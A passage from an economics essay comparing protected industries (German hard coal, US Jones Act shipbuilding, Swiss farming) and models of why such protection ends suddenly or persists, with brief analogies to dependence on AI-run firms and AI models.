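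Protection may also have kept other jobs away. Brauers and colleagues describe how mining and steel companies in the Ruhr held on to unused land because they feared new employers would take their skilled workers. *Lessons from Germany's hard coal mining phase-out* (Oei and colleagues, 2019) concluded that a faster exit would have been much less expensive and made room for new industries.

### The argument from supply security

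The mining association called hard coal Germany's number one energy reserve and argued that keeping a small core of working mines would insure the country against trouble abroad. This argument became less persuasive as more countries exported coal. Between 1975 and the mid-2000s, overseas trade in hard coal grew almost sixfold. China, Russia, Colombia, Indonesia and Venezuela joined older exporters such as the United States, Australia, Poland and Canada. In 2004, German mines produced 26 million tonnes, while international trade totalled 755 million. When China cut its exports, other countries more than made up the difference.

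A shortage of coke in 2004 briefly revived the argument. Chinese coke rose to $500 a tonne, and full-page newspaper advertisements warned that the world market was ruining medium-sized German firms. RAG offered coke at a guaranteed €190 a tonne and proposed a new mine near Hamm, which would have taken years to open. By 2006 Chinese coke cost $125 a tonne, making it cheaper for German buyers than RAG's guaranteed price, even with transport.

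Frondel and colleagues compared the subsidies to an insurance policy whose premium exceeds the value of what it insures. This comparison is too simple, because losing a cheap input can still be very costly when σ is low.

A stronger objection to the mines was that Germany could stockpile imported coal instead. Neu estimated that this would protect against interruptions for a tenth of what the mines cost. At the price Sinn gave for American coal, the €3.7 billion spent on subsidies in 2001 would have bought about 88 million tonnes, more than the 66 million tonnes Germany used in 2004. Storage would have cost extra, and working mines would have been more useful in a cut-off lasting many years, because a stockpile runs out.

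Sinn and Frondel et al. also noted that mining uses up the reserve it is supposed to protect. They preferred to leave the coal in the ground for later generations, but those generations would need miners who knew how to extract it.

Having many suppliers protects a country only if they are unlikely to fail together. Australia and Colombia will rarely stop exporting coal in the same year, but food and power companies in ten countries might all depend on the same few AI models. Buying from more countries would then provide much less security than it did with coal.

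### The 2007 agreement

On 7 February 2007 the federal government, the two coal states (North Rhine-Westphalia and Saarland), RAG and the miners' union (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestags, 2017) agreed to end subsidised mining by the end of 2018. In December, parliament passed the law to implement the agreement.

The miners got time and money. Thoben, North Rhine-Westphalia's economics minister, said the federal government and the state would provide almost €20 billion more by 2019. That is about €600,000 for each of the 32,000 remaining miners, though part of it paid for closing the mines. The mining companies would reduce their workforce without hardship, largely through early retirement. Deutsche Steinkohle AG, RAG's mining subsidiary, supported the law because it gave the company a reliable long-term plan.

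The agreement also had to cover costs that would never end. Mining had lowered the ground across the Ruhr, and water has to be pumped out of the old workings indefinitely. The Bundestag put the money needed for these permanent tasks at up to €6.9 billion. A new foundation, RAG-Stiftung, took over the company's shares from E.ON, RWE and ThyssenKrupp and was to fund the tasks from its assets, chiefly the profitable chemicals, energy and property businesses that became Evonik. If those assets fell short, the two states would cover the shortfall, with the federal government contributing a third.

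The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll 47. Sitzung* (2007) records motions against these terms from the liberal FDP, which wanted a quicker exit, and from the Left, which wanted to put the company into a public foundation and stop Evonik's stock market listing. A later EU proposal would have ended the subsidies in October 2014, according to the think tank cep, but the rules ministers adopted in December 2010 let Germany keep its 2018 end date. The Saarland mines closed early, in 2012, after mining caused an earthquake there.

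### Whether a visible cost ended the support

Subsidies rose almost every year while electricity customers paid much of the cost through their bills. They peaked in the year the cost moved into the budget, then fell every year until at least 2005. In March 1997 the governments, companies and unions agreed to cut annual output to 37 million tonnes of coal equivalent by 2002, according to the European Commission. Once the cost was in the budget, coal topped the federal government's regular list of its largest subsidies, where it competed openly with everything else. By contrast, shippers and their customers have paid most of the extra cost of American-built ships, which have been protected since 1920.

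The order of events fits the idea that the subsidies lost support because they became more visible, but the evidence is limited. Customers could already see the levy on their bills, and one challenged it in the constitutional court. Taxpayers had also paid openly for steelmakers' coal since the 1960s, and that subsidy grew for decades. The government's economic advisers had criticised the subsidies since the early 1980s. Neu observed that after the court ruling the parties mainly looked for another way to raise the same money. In 2001 Sinn thought the switch to budget funding had made little difference.

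Other pressures grew at the same time. European and world trade rules on subsidies became stricter, the electricity market opened to competition in 1998, and public debt rose. The number of miners also fell, leaving fewer voters whose jobs were at stake. Any of these could have contributed to the end of mining, and in models of how industries lose political support, a shrinking workforce is a cause in itself.

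Even in the budget, the cost was harder to see because the federal and state governments shared it. North Rhine-Westphalia's budget paid about 15% of the subsidies on average, so the mining association could describe the state as a net winner. Frondel and colleagues calculated that the state's residents paid about 35%, because they also paid federal taxes and the levy.

By 2007 the mines received more from the subsidy ($3.3 billion) than from selling coal ($2.9 billion), according to a press report quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Germany to Stop Subsidizing Coal*. The report also said the federal government had decided that the subsidy was unaffordable. But the gap g had been about as large twenty years earlier, so its size alone can't explain why the government stopped paying when it did.

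### After Russia cut off the gas

Russia stopped sending gas through its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August 2022, less than four years after the last mine closed. Power companies wanted more coal to replace gas, and the average import price for the year reached €326 per tonne of coal equivalent, according to VDKi's *Annual Report 2023* (2023). That was more than the €250 it cost to mine a tonne in Germany in 2018. At that 2018 cost, g would have been about 0.8, below 1 for the first time in decades.

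Keeping the mines open would still have lost money. If Germany had gone on producing 10 million tonnes a year at €250 a tonne, the mines would have lost about €4.9 billion from 2019 to 2021, when imports cost €80, €63 and €119 a tonne. In 2022 they would have saved about €0.8 billion. To break even on price alone, years like 2022 would have to be about twice as common as ordinary ones. This calculation counts a tonne of German coal as a tonne of coal equivalent and leaves out any rise in mining costs, which would have made the losses larger.

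Germany's imports of hard coal and coke rose from 41.0 million tonnes in 2021 to 44.6 million in 2022, even though the EU banned Russian coal in August 2022. Domestic coal would have been worth more if Germany had been unable to import any. More coal could not have replaced all the missing gas, because it can substitute for gas in power generation but not in gas boilers or in chemical plants that use gas as a raw material.

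Economists disagreed about what losing Russian energy would cost. In *What if?*, published in March 2022, Bachmann, Baqaee and seven colleagues estimated that stopping imports immediately would lower German GDP by 0.5 to 3% in the short run. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, put the loss at up to 5% in a severe scenario. The economist Tom Krebs thought it could reach 12%.

Much of the disagreement was about σ. In a cut-off, people lose a quantity of the input and the price rises until they can manage with what is left. If a fraction q of the usual amount remains, the loss is:

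loss = 1 − [1 − s + s·q^(1−1/σ)]^(1/(1−1/σ))

Suppose a country spends 1% of its income on gas and loses 30% of its gas supply. The effect depends on σ, which measures how far firms and households can adapt. Income falls by 0.4% if σ is 0.5, by 2.3% if σ is 0.1, and by 15% if σ is 0.04. If σ is exactly zero, the whole economy shrinks in proportion to the gas supply, and income falls by 30%. Small differences in σ therefore change the loss greatly, and nobody could measure them in advance.

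Germany adapted to the loss of Russian gas better than the pessimists expected. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, who had taken the optimistic side in the debate, found in *The Power of Substitution* (2023) that gas use fell by about 20% and that Germany replaced much of the Russian gas with imports from other countries. The recession was mild. A mild winter helped, and because Russia reduced deliveries over several months, companies could fill their storage tanks before the flow stopped.

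## American-built ships, protected since 1920

Germany stopped mining hard coal when its own coal cost about three times as much as imported coal. The United States still reserves its coastal trade for American-built ships, although a new tanker from an American yard costs more than four times as much as one from an Asian yard. The rule is part of the Merchant Marine Act of 1920, known as the Jones Act.

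### What the law requires

Any ship that carries cargo between two American ports must be built in an American yard, fly the American flag, and have American owners and a mostly American crew. These rules cover Alaska, Hawaii and Puerto Rico as well as the mainland, but not foreign trade, nearly all of which travels on foreign ships.

Congress had already barred foreign-owned ships from coastal trade in 1817, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2019 report *Shipping Under the Jones Act*. American yards hardly needed protection then, because they had plenty of large timber and built wooden ships cheaply. They lost this advantage to Scotland and England in the second half of the 19th century, when iron steamships replaced wooden sailing ships.

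Customers soon looked for ways around the rule. In 1891 a merchant sent 250 kegs of nails from New York to California by way of Belgium, using a different foreign ship for each leg, apparently because this was cheaper than a direct voyage on an American ship. A court found the trip legal, and Congress then banned such detours. Other merchants sent goods bound for Alaska by rail to Vancouver and loaded them onto foreign ships there. Senator Jones closed that route in 1920 with wording that covered journeys "by land and water". This also brought the freight back to Seattle, in his home state.

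The main public argument for the 1920 act was defence. When the First World War began, European countries used their ships for the war or kept them in port, leaving Americans without enough ships for their own trade. The act therefore declared that the country needed a merchant fleet able to carry most of its commerce and to support the navy in wartime. A minority of the House committee that considered the bill warned that ships would cost more if owners could buy only from American yards. These members thought American shipbuilders would learn to compete once they had to.

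### How the price gap grew

The minority was right about prices. The ratios up to the 1990s and the tanker ratio for the 2010s come from the Congressional Research Service.

| Date | American price ÷ foreign price |
|---|---|
| 1922 | 1.2 |
| 1930s | 1.5 |
| 1950s | 2 |
| 1990s | 3 |
| 2010s, tankers | about 4 |
| 2013, container ships | more than 5 |
| 2026, medium-sized tankers | at least 4.7 |

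The 2013 figure is for two container ships that the shipping company Matson ordered for about $209 million each. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Do Philly-made Aker ships cost >5X Asia ships?* quotes a consultancy's estimate that Asian yards would have charged less than a fifth of that. For 2026, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes the law, compares a price of at least $240 million for an American-built tanker with $51 million for one built abroad. The American price is an energy company's estimate, because no American yard has delivered a tanker of this kind since 2017.

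These ratios are direct estimates of the cost gap, g, as long as prices reflect costs. Neither side's prices match its costs exactly. The Philadelphia yard was still losing money in 2023, and Asian yards often sell ships for no more than they cost to build.

Part of the gap comes from productivity. After the Second World War, Japan rebuilt its bombed shipyards around standard ship designs, and each yard specialised in one or two of them. According to Olney's *Cabotage Sabotage?* (2020), Japanese yards became twice as productive as American ones, and South Korea and China later copied many of their methods. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Commercial Shipbuilding in a Global Context* (2023) also attributes the gap to welders' wages, exchange rates and the lack of exports, which keeps American yards too small to spread their costs over many ships. At the end of 2022, American yards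 had five large ships on order, compared with 1,794 in China, 734 in South Korea and 587 in Japan.

River barges show how much the number of orders matters. American yards build around 1,000 of them in a typical year and seem to do it fairly efficiently. They build only two or three ocean-going ships a year, and orders for container ships are sometimes several years apart. Barges are also much simpler than ocean-going ships, so more orders alone might not make American ships competitive.

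Foreign governments subsidise their shipbuilders, as supporters of the law point out. State-owned yards built 64% of China's tonnage in 2021, and South Korea has repeatedly bailed out its shipbuilding companies. While the subsidies last, they increase what Americans lose by building their own ships, because a lower price saves the buyer the same amount whether it comes from a subsidy or something else.

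Protection probably isn't the only reason American yards declined. British yards also declined under the same Asian competition, and Olney uses their output to separate the effect of that competition from conditions in the United States. The end of a federal construction subsidy also mattered. Until the 1980s, the government paid American yards so that owners could buy their ships at the world price. The yards built 15 to 25 ships a year in the 1970s but only about five in the 1980s, and some observers see the end of the subsidy as the main cause.

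### How buyers avoided American ships

Shipping companies could delay buying an American ship by keeping an old one. Owners elsewhere usually scrap a ship after 15 to 20 years, but in 2007 almost two-thirds of the ocean-going Jones Act fleet was at least 21 years old. In 2015 the *El Faro*, a 40-year-old cargo ship, sank in a hurricane, killing all 33 people on board. The captain's choice of route was the main cause, but the ship's age made survival less likely because it had open lifeboats, which the rules no longer allowed on newer ships.

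Canada had a similar problem on the Great Lakes. While it charged a 25% tariff on imported new ships, Canadian owners added none to their fleet. After the government dropped the tariff in 2010, they had more than 35 built abroad.

Other American companies switched to seagoing barges pushed by tugs. These are cheaper to build and need fewer crew for the same cargo, but they are slower and handle rough seas less well. By 2019 they carried more coastal cargo than ships did. Nearly all containers moving between mainland ports travel by truck or train, and pipelines took over much of the fuel transport.

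Some buyers avoided domestic shipping by importing goods instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Shipbuilding to Improve Domestic Supply Chains* (2025) reports that Puerto Rico buys rice from China instead of the mainland. A fertiliser company in Louisiana found it cheaper to bring phosphate rock from Peru than from Florida. Texas and Louisiana export ammonia, while California imports it. A law meant to reduce dependence on foreign ships has therefore made some Americans more dependent on foreign goods, which foreign ships deliver.

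Olney tested whether such cases are typical by comparing domestic waterborne shipments with imports and with domestic shipments by other means. Between 1997 and 2016, a 10% fall in the capacity of the Jones Act fleet reduced domestic waterborne shipments by 8.5%. The effect was larger in coastal states, where buyers could more easily turn to imports.

The fleet shrank from 434 ocean-going ships in 1950 to 181 in 2000 and 93 in 2025. Individual ships have become much larger, but the fleet's total capacity in 2018 was still below its 1950 level. After the Second World War, 64 private American yards could build large merchant ships, but only a handful can now. Most of the remaining ships serve Alaska, Hawaii and Puerto Rico, which have no practical land route to the mainland, or carry fuel to Florida, which has no pipeline from the main network.

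### A large gap and a small national loss

The direct cost of American-built ships is tiny compared with the national economy. If American yards delivered five ships a year at $240 million each, and the same ships cost $51 million each abroad, buyers would pay an extra $0.95 billion a year. An American crew, with the related insurance and maintenance, adds about $6 million a year per ship, or almost $0.6 billion for 93 ships. The total is about $1.5 billion a year, or 0.005% of an economy of roughly $30 trillion. If the foreign price halved, g would double from 4.7 to 9.4, but the extra cost of the five ships would rise only to $1.07 billion.

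This calculation leaves out everyone who stopped using American ships because of the price. Kellogg and Sweeney (2025), in *Impacts of the Jones Act on U.S. Petroleum Markets*, estimated some of that hidden cost for oil and fuel. Refineries on the Gulf Coast export fuel as far as Asia, while the East Coast imports the same fuels from across the Atlantic. In 2018 and 2019, petrol cost $2.19 a barrel more on the East Coast than on the Gulf Coast. Shipping it from Houston on a foreign tanker would have cost about $1.23 a barrel to Florida and $1.84 to New York, so traders could have profited if the law had allowed it.

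Kellogg and Sweeney estimated, month by month, which Gulf Coast exports traders would have sent to the East Coast instead without the Jones Act. Shipments would have risen from 253 million to 371 million barrels a year. The country would have gained $403 million, with consumers gaining $769 million and oil and fuel producers losing $367 million. East Coast petrol would have cost 63 cents a barrel less, or 1.5 cents a gallon. The model holds production and consumption fixed, so the long-run gain would probably be larger.

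Estimates for the whole economy vary much more. In 2002, the US International Trade Commission (USITC) estimated the yearly gain from repeal at about $656 million, using 1999 data. *The Economic Effects of Significant U.S. Import Restraints*, an earlier USITC study by Arce, Benjamin and colleagues, found a gain of $1.3 billion using 1996 data, and Olney cites a 1991 figure of $10 billion. The largest estimate, $19 billion, comes from a study for the OECD cited by Kellogg and Sweeney, and applies if demand for domestic freight responds strongly to price. These estimates range from less than 0.01% to a little under 0.2% of national income at the time.

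Olney gives a larger estimate, that the shrinking fleet raised consumer prices in coastal states by 1.35% between 1997 and 2016. This would cost a household that spends $50,000 a year about $675. But Olney calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The national loss would also be smaller than the loss to buyers, because higher prices mean more income for some American sellers.

The burden is also uneven. Kellogg and Sweeney cite an estimate that the law costs consumers in Puerto Rico $691 million a year, or more than $200 per person. A mainland company that finds ships too expensive can use a train, but an island can avoid American ships only by importing from abroad. σ is therefore lower there for goods that must come from the mainland.

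### Whether the law delivered ships, crews and yards for war

Supporters say the law gives the country the cargo ships it would need in a war, along with the sailors to crew them and the yards to build and repair them. The Lexington Institute (2026), a think tank that supports the law, also notes that 105 countries restrict their coastal trade in some way.

Ships have been the law's smallest contribution. The armed forces depend mainly on three other fleets, made up mostly of foreign-built ships. When the United States moved its army to Saudi Arabia in 1990 and 1991, the contribution of Jones Act ships was "marginal at most", according to the Cato Institute (2020). Commercial ships have also become less useful to the military. The largest container ships need deep ports with cranes, while the military wants medium-sized ships that can unload themselves at damaged ports.

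Even the military finds American-built ships too expensive. The Navy estimated that building new cargo ships in the United States for its reserve would cost 26 times as much as buying used foreign ones. The estimate explains why the Navy preferred used ships, but it is little help in measuring the productivity gap, g, because it compares new ships with old ones. Seven of the 12 newest ships in one of the fleets that carry military supplies were built in China.

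The law has done more to keep trained crews. Ocean-going Jones Act ships employed about 3,380 mariners in 2018. That was 29% of the 11,678 that the Maritime Administration, the federal shipping agency, thought necessary to sail the government's reserve ships and the commercial fleet at the same time. The agency expected to have enough mariners for the first 180 days of a war but about 1,800 too few after that, when crews would need relief. The pool of mariners had shrunk from 25,000 in 1991. Crews on seagoing barges can't fill the gap because they aren't qualified to sail the reserve ships.

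The government also pays for crews directly. It gives the owners of 60 American-flagged ships in foreign trade about $5 million per ship each year, and reserves military and food-aid cargoes for American-flagged ships. The payments total about $300 million a year and support 2,386 mariners, which works out to $126,000 per mariner. The owners can buy their ships abroad, so none of the money goes to expensive American construction.

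Large commercial shipbuilding has nearly disappeared. Two yards, in Philadelphia and San Diego, built most of the large merchant ships delivered from 2010 to 2023. The San Diego yard relies mainly on Navy orders. The Philadelphia yard ran out of commercial orders and nearly shut down before the government ordered five training ships. The Defense Department called American shipbuilding "a key vulnerability" in 2021. In testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, a shipbuilding industry representative objected that the usual tonnage figures leave out warships and much of the work on smaller boats. But the yards that build small boats don't have dry docks big enough for ocean-going ships. The Maritime Administration says a shortage of large docks already delays repairs to the reserve fleet.

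The surviving yards also depend on foreign suppliers. The Coast Guard counts a ship as American-built if Americans assemble it and make the main parts of its hull and superstructure, so yards can import the engine and often the propeller. Yards in Philadelphia and San Diego have used South Korean designs. Shipyard unions sued in 2007 to stop this practice and lost, after the yards argued that a stricter rule would raise prices and further reduce orders. Like India's hand weavers, American shipbuilders kept their legal protection while outsiders supplied essential parts.

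It is hard to know how much American shipbuilding would remain without the law. The Congressional Research Service thinks the law probably supports all of the country's commercial shipbuilding, since owners who are free to buy foreign ships do so. Repeal might close the last commercial yards. But cheaper ships could win cargo back from trains and barges, creating jobs for American crews and repair work for American yards. After repeal, the government could buy military cargo ships from American yards and pay for them as it does for other defence equipment.

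### Why the rule outlasted the capability

The Jones Act prevents Americans from using foreign ships in coastal trade, but it doesn't make anyone order an American ship. German coal policy paid for actual tonnes of coal, so the mines kept producing while the money lasted. Because a law that only excludes outsiders can remain in force after most customers have left, the number of ships, crews and working yards is a better measure of whether the capability has survived than the law itself.

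Such a law also becomes easier to keep as customers leave. Companies that have switched to trucks or imports no longer pay for American ships, and most people don't notice an extra cent or two on a gallon of petrol. The cost doesn't appear in the government's budget, as Germany's later coal subsidies did. Shipowners, yards and unions have much more at stake than the average consumer. Lyndon Johnson's administration appears to have been the only one in modern times to call for repeal.

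A law that reserved part of food production for human-run firms could fail in the same way. If it covered flour mills but not bread, for example, bakeries could close and shops could import bread made by AI-run firms. The law would still be in force, but few people would know how to run a mill. A government that wanted to keep the mills working would have to buy their flour or pay someone else to buy it.

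### Rebuilding plans and the waiver of 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed an order to revive American shipbuilding with new incentives. Members of both parties have supported the SHIPS for America Act, which aims to expand the country's shipyards and fleet. Representative Kelly offered a version of it in the House in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The administration published a Maritime Action Plan early in 2026, with billions of dollars of public and private investment. The American Maritime Partnership, which represents the industry, had argued in *Staying Afloat* (2024) for new support for ships in foreign trade while leaving the Jones Act unchanged.

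On 17 March 2026, about a month after the administration published its plan, the Department of Homeland Security issued a 60-day waiver that let foreign ships carry fuel, fertiliser and other products between American ports. The war with Iran had disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and pushed up fuel prices. The administration has extended the waiver three times, most recently until at least mid-February 2027, and it is the longest in the law's history.

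Presidents and Congress have often set the rule aside in the emergencies for which the law was supposed to provide ships, including both world wars and several hurricanes. In the first eight months of the 2026 waiver, foreign ships carried about 90 million barrels of petroleum, according to The Maritime Executive's *White House Extends Jones Act Waiver Into 2027* (2026). At that rate they would carry about 136 million barrels a year, similar to the 118 million extra barrels that Kellogg and Sweeney expected after full repeal. But the waiver figure includes shipments to California, and American tankers could have carried some of the petroleum.

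The effect on fuel prices was probably small. MarineLink's *White House to Extend Jones Act Shipping Waiver* (2026) quotes analysts who expected savings of pennies per gallon. Reed Smith's *New Jones Act waiver* (2026), a law firm's note, had given reasons to expect a small effect. Jones Act ships carry little of the country's oil, many of their customers have long contracts they must pay for even if they use other ships, and the war had made foreign tankers scarce and expensive.

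American shipowners objected that the waiver undermined the plans to rebuild their industry. Aaron Smith, who heads an association of offshore vessel owners, said each extension signaled to investors that the market for American ships could vanish at any time. The argument has some force, because an owner who pays nearly five times the world price for a ship needs decades of protected income and can charge the most during shortages. In August the government cut the list of eligible goods and required the Maritime Administration to check for an available American ship before each voyage. The government had granted about 300 waivers under the first two rounds, but granted only about 48 between August and mid-November.

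## When voters and governments stop paying

On 27 September 2026 Swiss voters rejected a proposal that their country aim to produce at least 70% of its own food within ten years, up from just under half now. According to Le News' *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security* (2026), 72.5% voted against it, as did every canton, on a turnout of about 47%.

Voters rarely decide so directly whether to pay for more self-reliance. But the Swiss vote was only about increasing it, and left in place the expensive support that farmers already receive.

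### What the Swiss already pay

The OECD found that prices paid to Swiss farmers were on average 43% above world prices in 2021–23, mostly because of high tariffs on imports above fixed quotas. On prices alone, the cost gap, g, is about 1.4, but this leaves out direct government payments to farmers. Support of all kinds made up 48% of farmers' gross receipts, so production that brought in 100 francs would have earned 52 francs at world prices. That gives a g of 100/52, or about 1.9. The true gap is probably between the two, because some of the payments are for looking after the landscape and the environment.

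The think tank Avenir Suisse (2025) put the cost in 2024 at 3.6 billion francs in direct payments and 3.1 billion through prices and markets. The total is roughly 740 francs per resident, or about 0.8% of GDP, which is more than twice the share that German hard coal cost at its peak. Switzerland also requires companies to keep emergency stocks of food, funded by levies on imports, according to the OECD's *Trends and evaluation of agricultural and food policies*.

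### What the proposal would have cost

The target was for the net self-sufficiency rate, the share of calories eaten in Switzerland that Swiss farms produce. The rate excludes meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on imported feed. It averaged 45% in 2022–24 and was 42% in 2024, according to the voting booklet, the Swiss Federal Council's *Volksabstimmung vom 27. September 2026* (2026). The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, aims for at least 50% by 2050.

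Much of the increase would have come from using land differently. More than half of Switzerland's arable land grows animal feed. A field of bread wheat feeds more people than a field of pig feed, because animals turn only part of what they eat into food for people. The Swiss Federal Council's message to parliament, *Botschaft zur Volksinitiative «Für eine sichere Ernährung»* (2025), cites a study which found that to reach a rate of 70%, the Swiss would have to eat about 70% less meat, and farmers would have to cut their animal numbers by almost half and grow 70% more bread grain.

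The government argued that such a fast change would need drastic measures, such as taxes on animal products or limits on feed. Farmers might have to abandon barns before they had paid for them, and the proposal promised them federal money to help them adjust. The government said it couldn't estimate this cost because it would depend on how the compensation worked. It also objected that the proposal would restrict people's choice of food.

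Voters therefore had no specific price to accept or reject. If each extra calorie needed the current average level of support, raising food self-sufficiency from 45% to 70% would cost about 3.7 billion francs more a year. The actual cost could be higher, because farmers already use the best land, or lower, because grain needs less land per calorie than meat. Supporters of the proposal wanted to redirect existing subsidies, and said three-quarters of the money went to animal production.

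Even at 70% self-sufficiency, Swiss farms would still have used imported fuel, fertiliser and some seed, much as Indian hand weavers use yarn from mills. The Federal Council warns that the self-sufficiency rate doesn't measure this dependence.

### Why the vote is hard to interpret

The proposal combined food security with less animal farming and stricter environmental rules. It would have put limits on nitrogen and phosphorus pollution into the constitution and aimed to reduce pesticide and fertiliser use. Jaberg (2026), in *The food security initiative*, asked in the headline whether the proposal meant more sustainable farming or a "vegan diktat". A voter willing to pay almost any price for more Swiss food could still have voted no in order to keep eating Swiss beef.

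Farmers themselves opposed the plan for greater self-reliance. The Zürcher Bauernverband, the farmers' association in the canton of Zurich, described an alliance of farming, restaurant, retail and mountain-region organisations campaigning for a no vote. Farmers tend to earn more per hectare from animals than from crops, so the plan threatened their income. An industry that benefits from protection won't necessarily support making the country more self-reliant.

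Earlier votes provide a little evidence. In 2017 more than three-quarters of Swiss voters approved a constitutional article on food security. In its *Botschaft zur Volksinitiative «Für Ernährungssicherheit»* (2015), the Federal Council had opposed the popular initiative that started the debate, and parliament wrote the milder text that voters approved. The article set no target, and the government considers it a statement of principle that required no new laws.

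In September 2018 Swiss voters rejected two more demanding proposals. "Fair Food" would have favoured regional food and raised standards for imports, and 61% voted against it. "Food Sovereignty" would have protected farmers from cheap imports and banned genetically modified crops, and 68% voted against it. Parliament had opposed Fair Food by 139 votes to 37 in the lower house and 34 to 1 in the upper (Swiss Federal Council, 2018). The Local reported strong support for both proposals in early polls, but that support fell after opponents warned of higher prices, less choice and conflicts with trade agreements.

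The Swiss approved food security as a principle and rejected three proposals with clearer costs. Warnings about prices may have changed people's minds in 2018, but most Swiss popular initiatives fail whatever their subject. On the day of the 2026 food vote, 70.1% of voters rejected an unrelated proposal on neutrality, almost as many as rejected the food target. In 2021 about 61% rejected a proposal on pesticides and clean water that came from the association behind the 2026 food initiative but set no target for self-sufficiency.

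The OECD notes that Swiss popular initiatives often ask for both more self-sufficiency and less environmental harm. A vote on the 70% target alone would have been a better test. The 2026 result is some evidence that voters who accept a g of 1.4 to 1.9 for half their food won't accept large changes to produce much more, but it is little evidence of whether they would stop paying for the half they already produce.

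### How protection can end suddenly

*Shifting Comparative Advantage and Senescent Industry Collapse* (Cassing and Hillman, 1986) presents a model in which an industry can lose its protection all at once, even if the outside price has been falling slowly for years, because the industry loses political influence as its workforce shrinks.

When the outside price falls, the producers with the highest costs close and their workers leave. The industry then has fewer voters and less money to spend on politics, so the government protects it less. This lowers the price at home and can force more producers to close. Whether this continues depends on how much protection the industry loses with each closure.

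The invented industry below starts with 100,000 workers. The last column shows the lowest outside price at which all the remaining producers can stay open, calculated as the highest cost minus the protection.

| Workers | Highest cost per unit among remaining producers | Protection per unit | Lowest outside price they can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $100 | $40 | $60 |
| 90,000 | $96 | $39 | $57 |
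| 80,000 | $92 | $37 | $55 |
| 70,000 | $88 | $34 | $54 |
| 60,000 | $84 | $29 | $55 |
| 50,000 | $80 | $20 | $60 |

As the outside price falls 10%, from $60 to $54, the industry gradually loses 30,000 workers, or 30% of its jobs, but it is still large enough to keep most of its protection. A further 2% fall, to $53, eliminates the remaining jobs. The next producers close, leaving 60,000 workers and less protection, so the survivors need an outside price of $55 to stay open. More of them close, and with 50,000 workers left, the rest need $60. Protection keeps shrinking, and even the best producers, whose costs are about $60, can't compete at $53 without it.

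The collapse happens because protection starts to fall faster than costs. When the workforce shrinks from 70,000 to 60,000, the highest cost falls by $4 but protection falls by $5. If protection had fallen by only $2 for every 10,000 jobs lost, each closure would have left the others safer, and the industry would have shrunk gradually.

The workers in this model leave for better pay in other industries, and people might similarly leave a self-reliant community that had become much poorer than its neighbours.

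### Why protection more often persists

Brainard and Verdier (1993), in *The Political Economy of Declining Industries*, object that Cassing and Hillman assumed how protection depends on an industry's size. The collapse comes from a bend in that assumed relationship. Brainard and Verdier instead derived the relationship from what owners and politicians want, and found that protection normally declines slowly and never ends.

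In their model, the outside price falls once. Each year the owners decide how much capacity to close, which is expensive to do quickly, and how much to offer a politician in return for protection. The politician cares about both contributions and public welfare. Call m the value the politician puts on a dollar of contributions, compared with a dollar of public benefit. A large industry gains more from each extra dollar on the price than a small one does, so it will pay for more protection. With the simple demand curve that Brainard and Verdier use, the result is:

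protection per unit = m × output

Protection this year keeps capacity open, and the owners of that capacity then have more reason to lobby next year. Output eventually settles at:

final output = outside price ÷ (1 − m)

Suppose the industry's nth unit costs n dollars to make, so at a price of $100 it makes 100 units. The outside price then falls to $60. Cutting output by x units in a year costs x² dollars, the owners value a dollar of next year's profit at 90 cents this year, and m is 0.2. The fourth and fifth columns add a fixed cost of $500 a year for lobbying.

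| Years after the price fall | Output without lobbying | Output (protection) with lobbying | Output with a fixed cost of lobbying | Protection with a fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 89 ($17.80) | 88 | $17.60 |
| 2 | 71 | 83 ($16.50) | 80 | $16.10 |
| 3 | 66 | 79 ($15.90) | 74 | $14.90 |
| 4 | 63 | 77 ($15.50) | 67 | $0 |
| 10 | 60 | 75 ($15.00) | 60 | $0 |

Output falls to 60 units without lobbying but only to 75 with it, and customers then pay $15 above the outside price for as long as the politician's preferences stay the same. The industry shrinks more slowly than it would in a free market and never fully adjusts.

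Protection can still collapse if lobbying has a cost that doesn't shrink with the industry, such as keeping an office and political contacts. In the example, the owners pay the $500 for three years. After that the industry is too small to justify lobbying, so protection drops from $14.90 to nothing. The owners would lobby forever if the fixed cost were below $450, and would never start if it were above about $690.

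Brainard and Verdier cite several studies of American industries that support the idea that protection persists. In two of them, industries with more protection before a round of international trade talks also kept more afterwards, even when the researchers allowed for differences such as growth rates. Brainard and Verdier said that only evidence could settle whether industries decline smoothly or suddenly, but they knew of no systematic comparison.

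An industry can lose most of its output even if its protection lasts. With m at 0.2, final output is always 25% higher than it would be in a free market, however low the outside price. If that price fell to $1, output would eventually fall from 100 units to 1.25, compared with 1 in a free market. The exact numbers depend on the example's simple cost curve, but something similar happened to American shipbuilding, which has lost nearly all its commercial output even though it still has legal protection.

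### Five industries compared

The table compares Swiss food with the industries in the previous four sections. The yearly cost is a share of national income.

| | Cloth (India) | Computers (Brazil) | Coal (Germany) | Ships (United States) | Food (Switzerland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost gap (g) | about 3 in 1820, probably wider now | 1.7–2 | 3–4 | at least 4.7 | 1.4–1.9 |
| Yearly cost | very small | up to 0.1% | 0.35% at its peak | 0.005% directly, up to 0.2% in total | about 0.8% |
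| Visibility of the cost | low | high for buyers | high | low | about half is in public budgets |
| Who paid | buyers, taxpayers and low-paid weavers | companies and public offices | electricity customers and taxpayers | shippers and their customers | taxpayers and shoppers |
| Trust in outside supply | low under British rule, high for Indian mills now | high among buyers, low in government | high by the 2000s | high in peacetime, low for war | moderate |
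| Duration | since 1950 | about 15 years | 60 years | since 1920 | since before the 1980s |
| Outcome | law remains, most of the market lost | protection ended | subsidies and mining ended | law remains, few yards left | support remains, higher target rejected |

Some of these entries are judgements. The cloth figure compares Indian and British cloth from two centuries ago, because the cost of protecting hand looms today is hard to measure. Trust is even harder to measure. "Moderate" seems fair for Switzerland, which gets more than half its calories from abroad but keeps compulsory stocks in case imports stop.

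### Where the gap fails to predict the outcome

The five cases don't fit a single critical gap above which protection ends and below which it survives. The United States still protects ships at a g of nearly 5, while Brazil stopped protecting computers at a g of about 2. Switzerland still supports its food production at a gap close to that of Brazilian computers. No critical value sorts more than three of the five cases correctly, which is no better than guessing that protection never ends.

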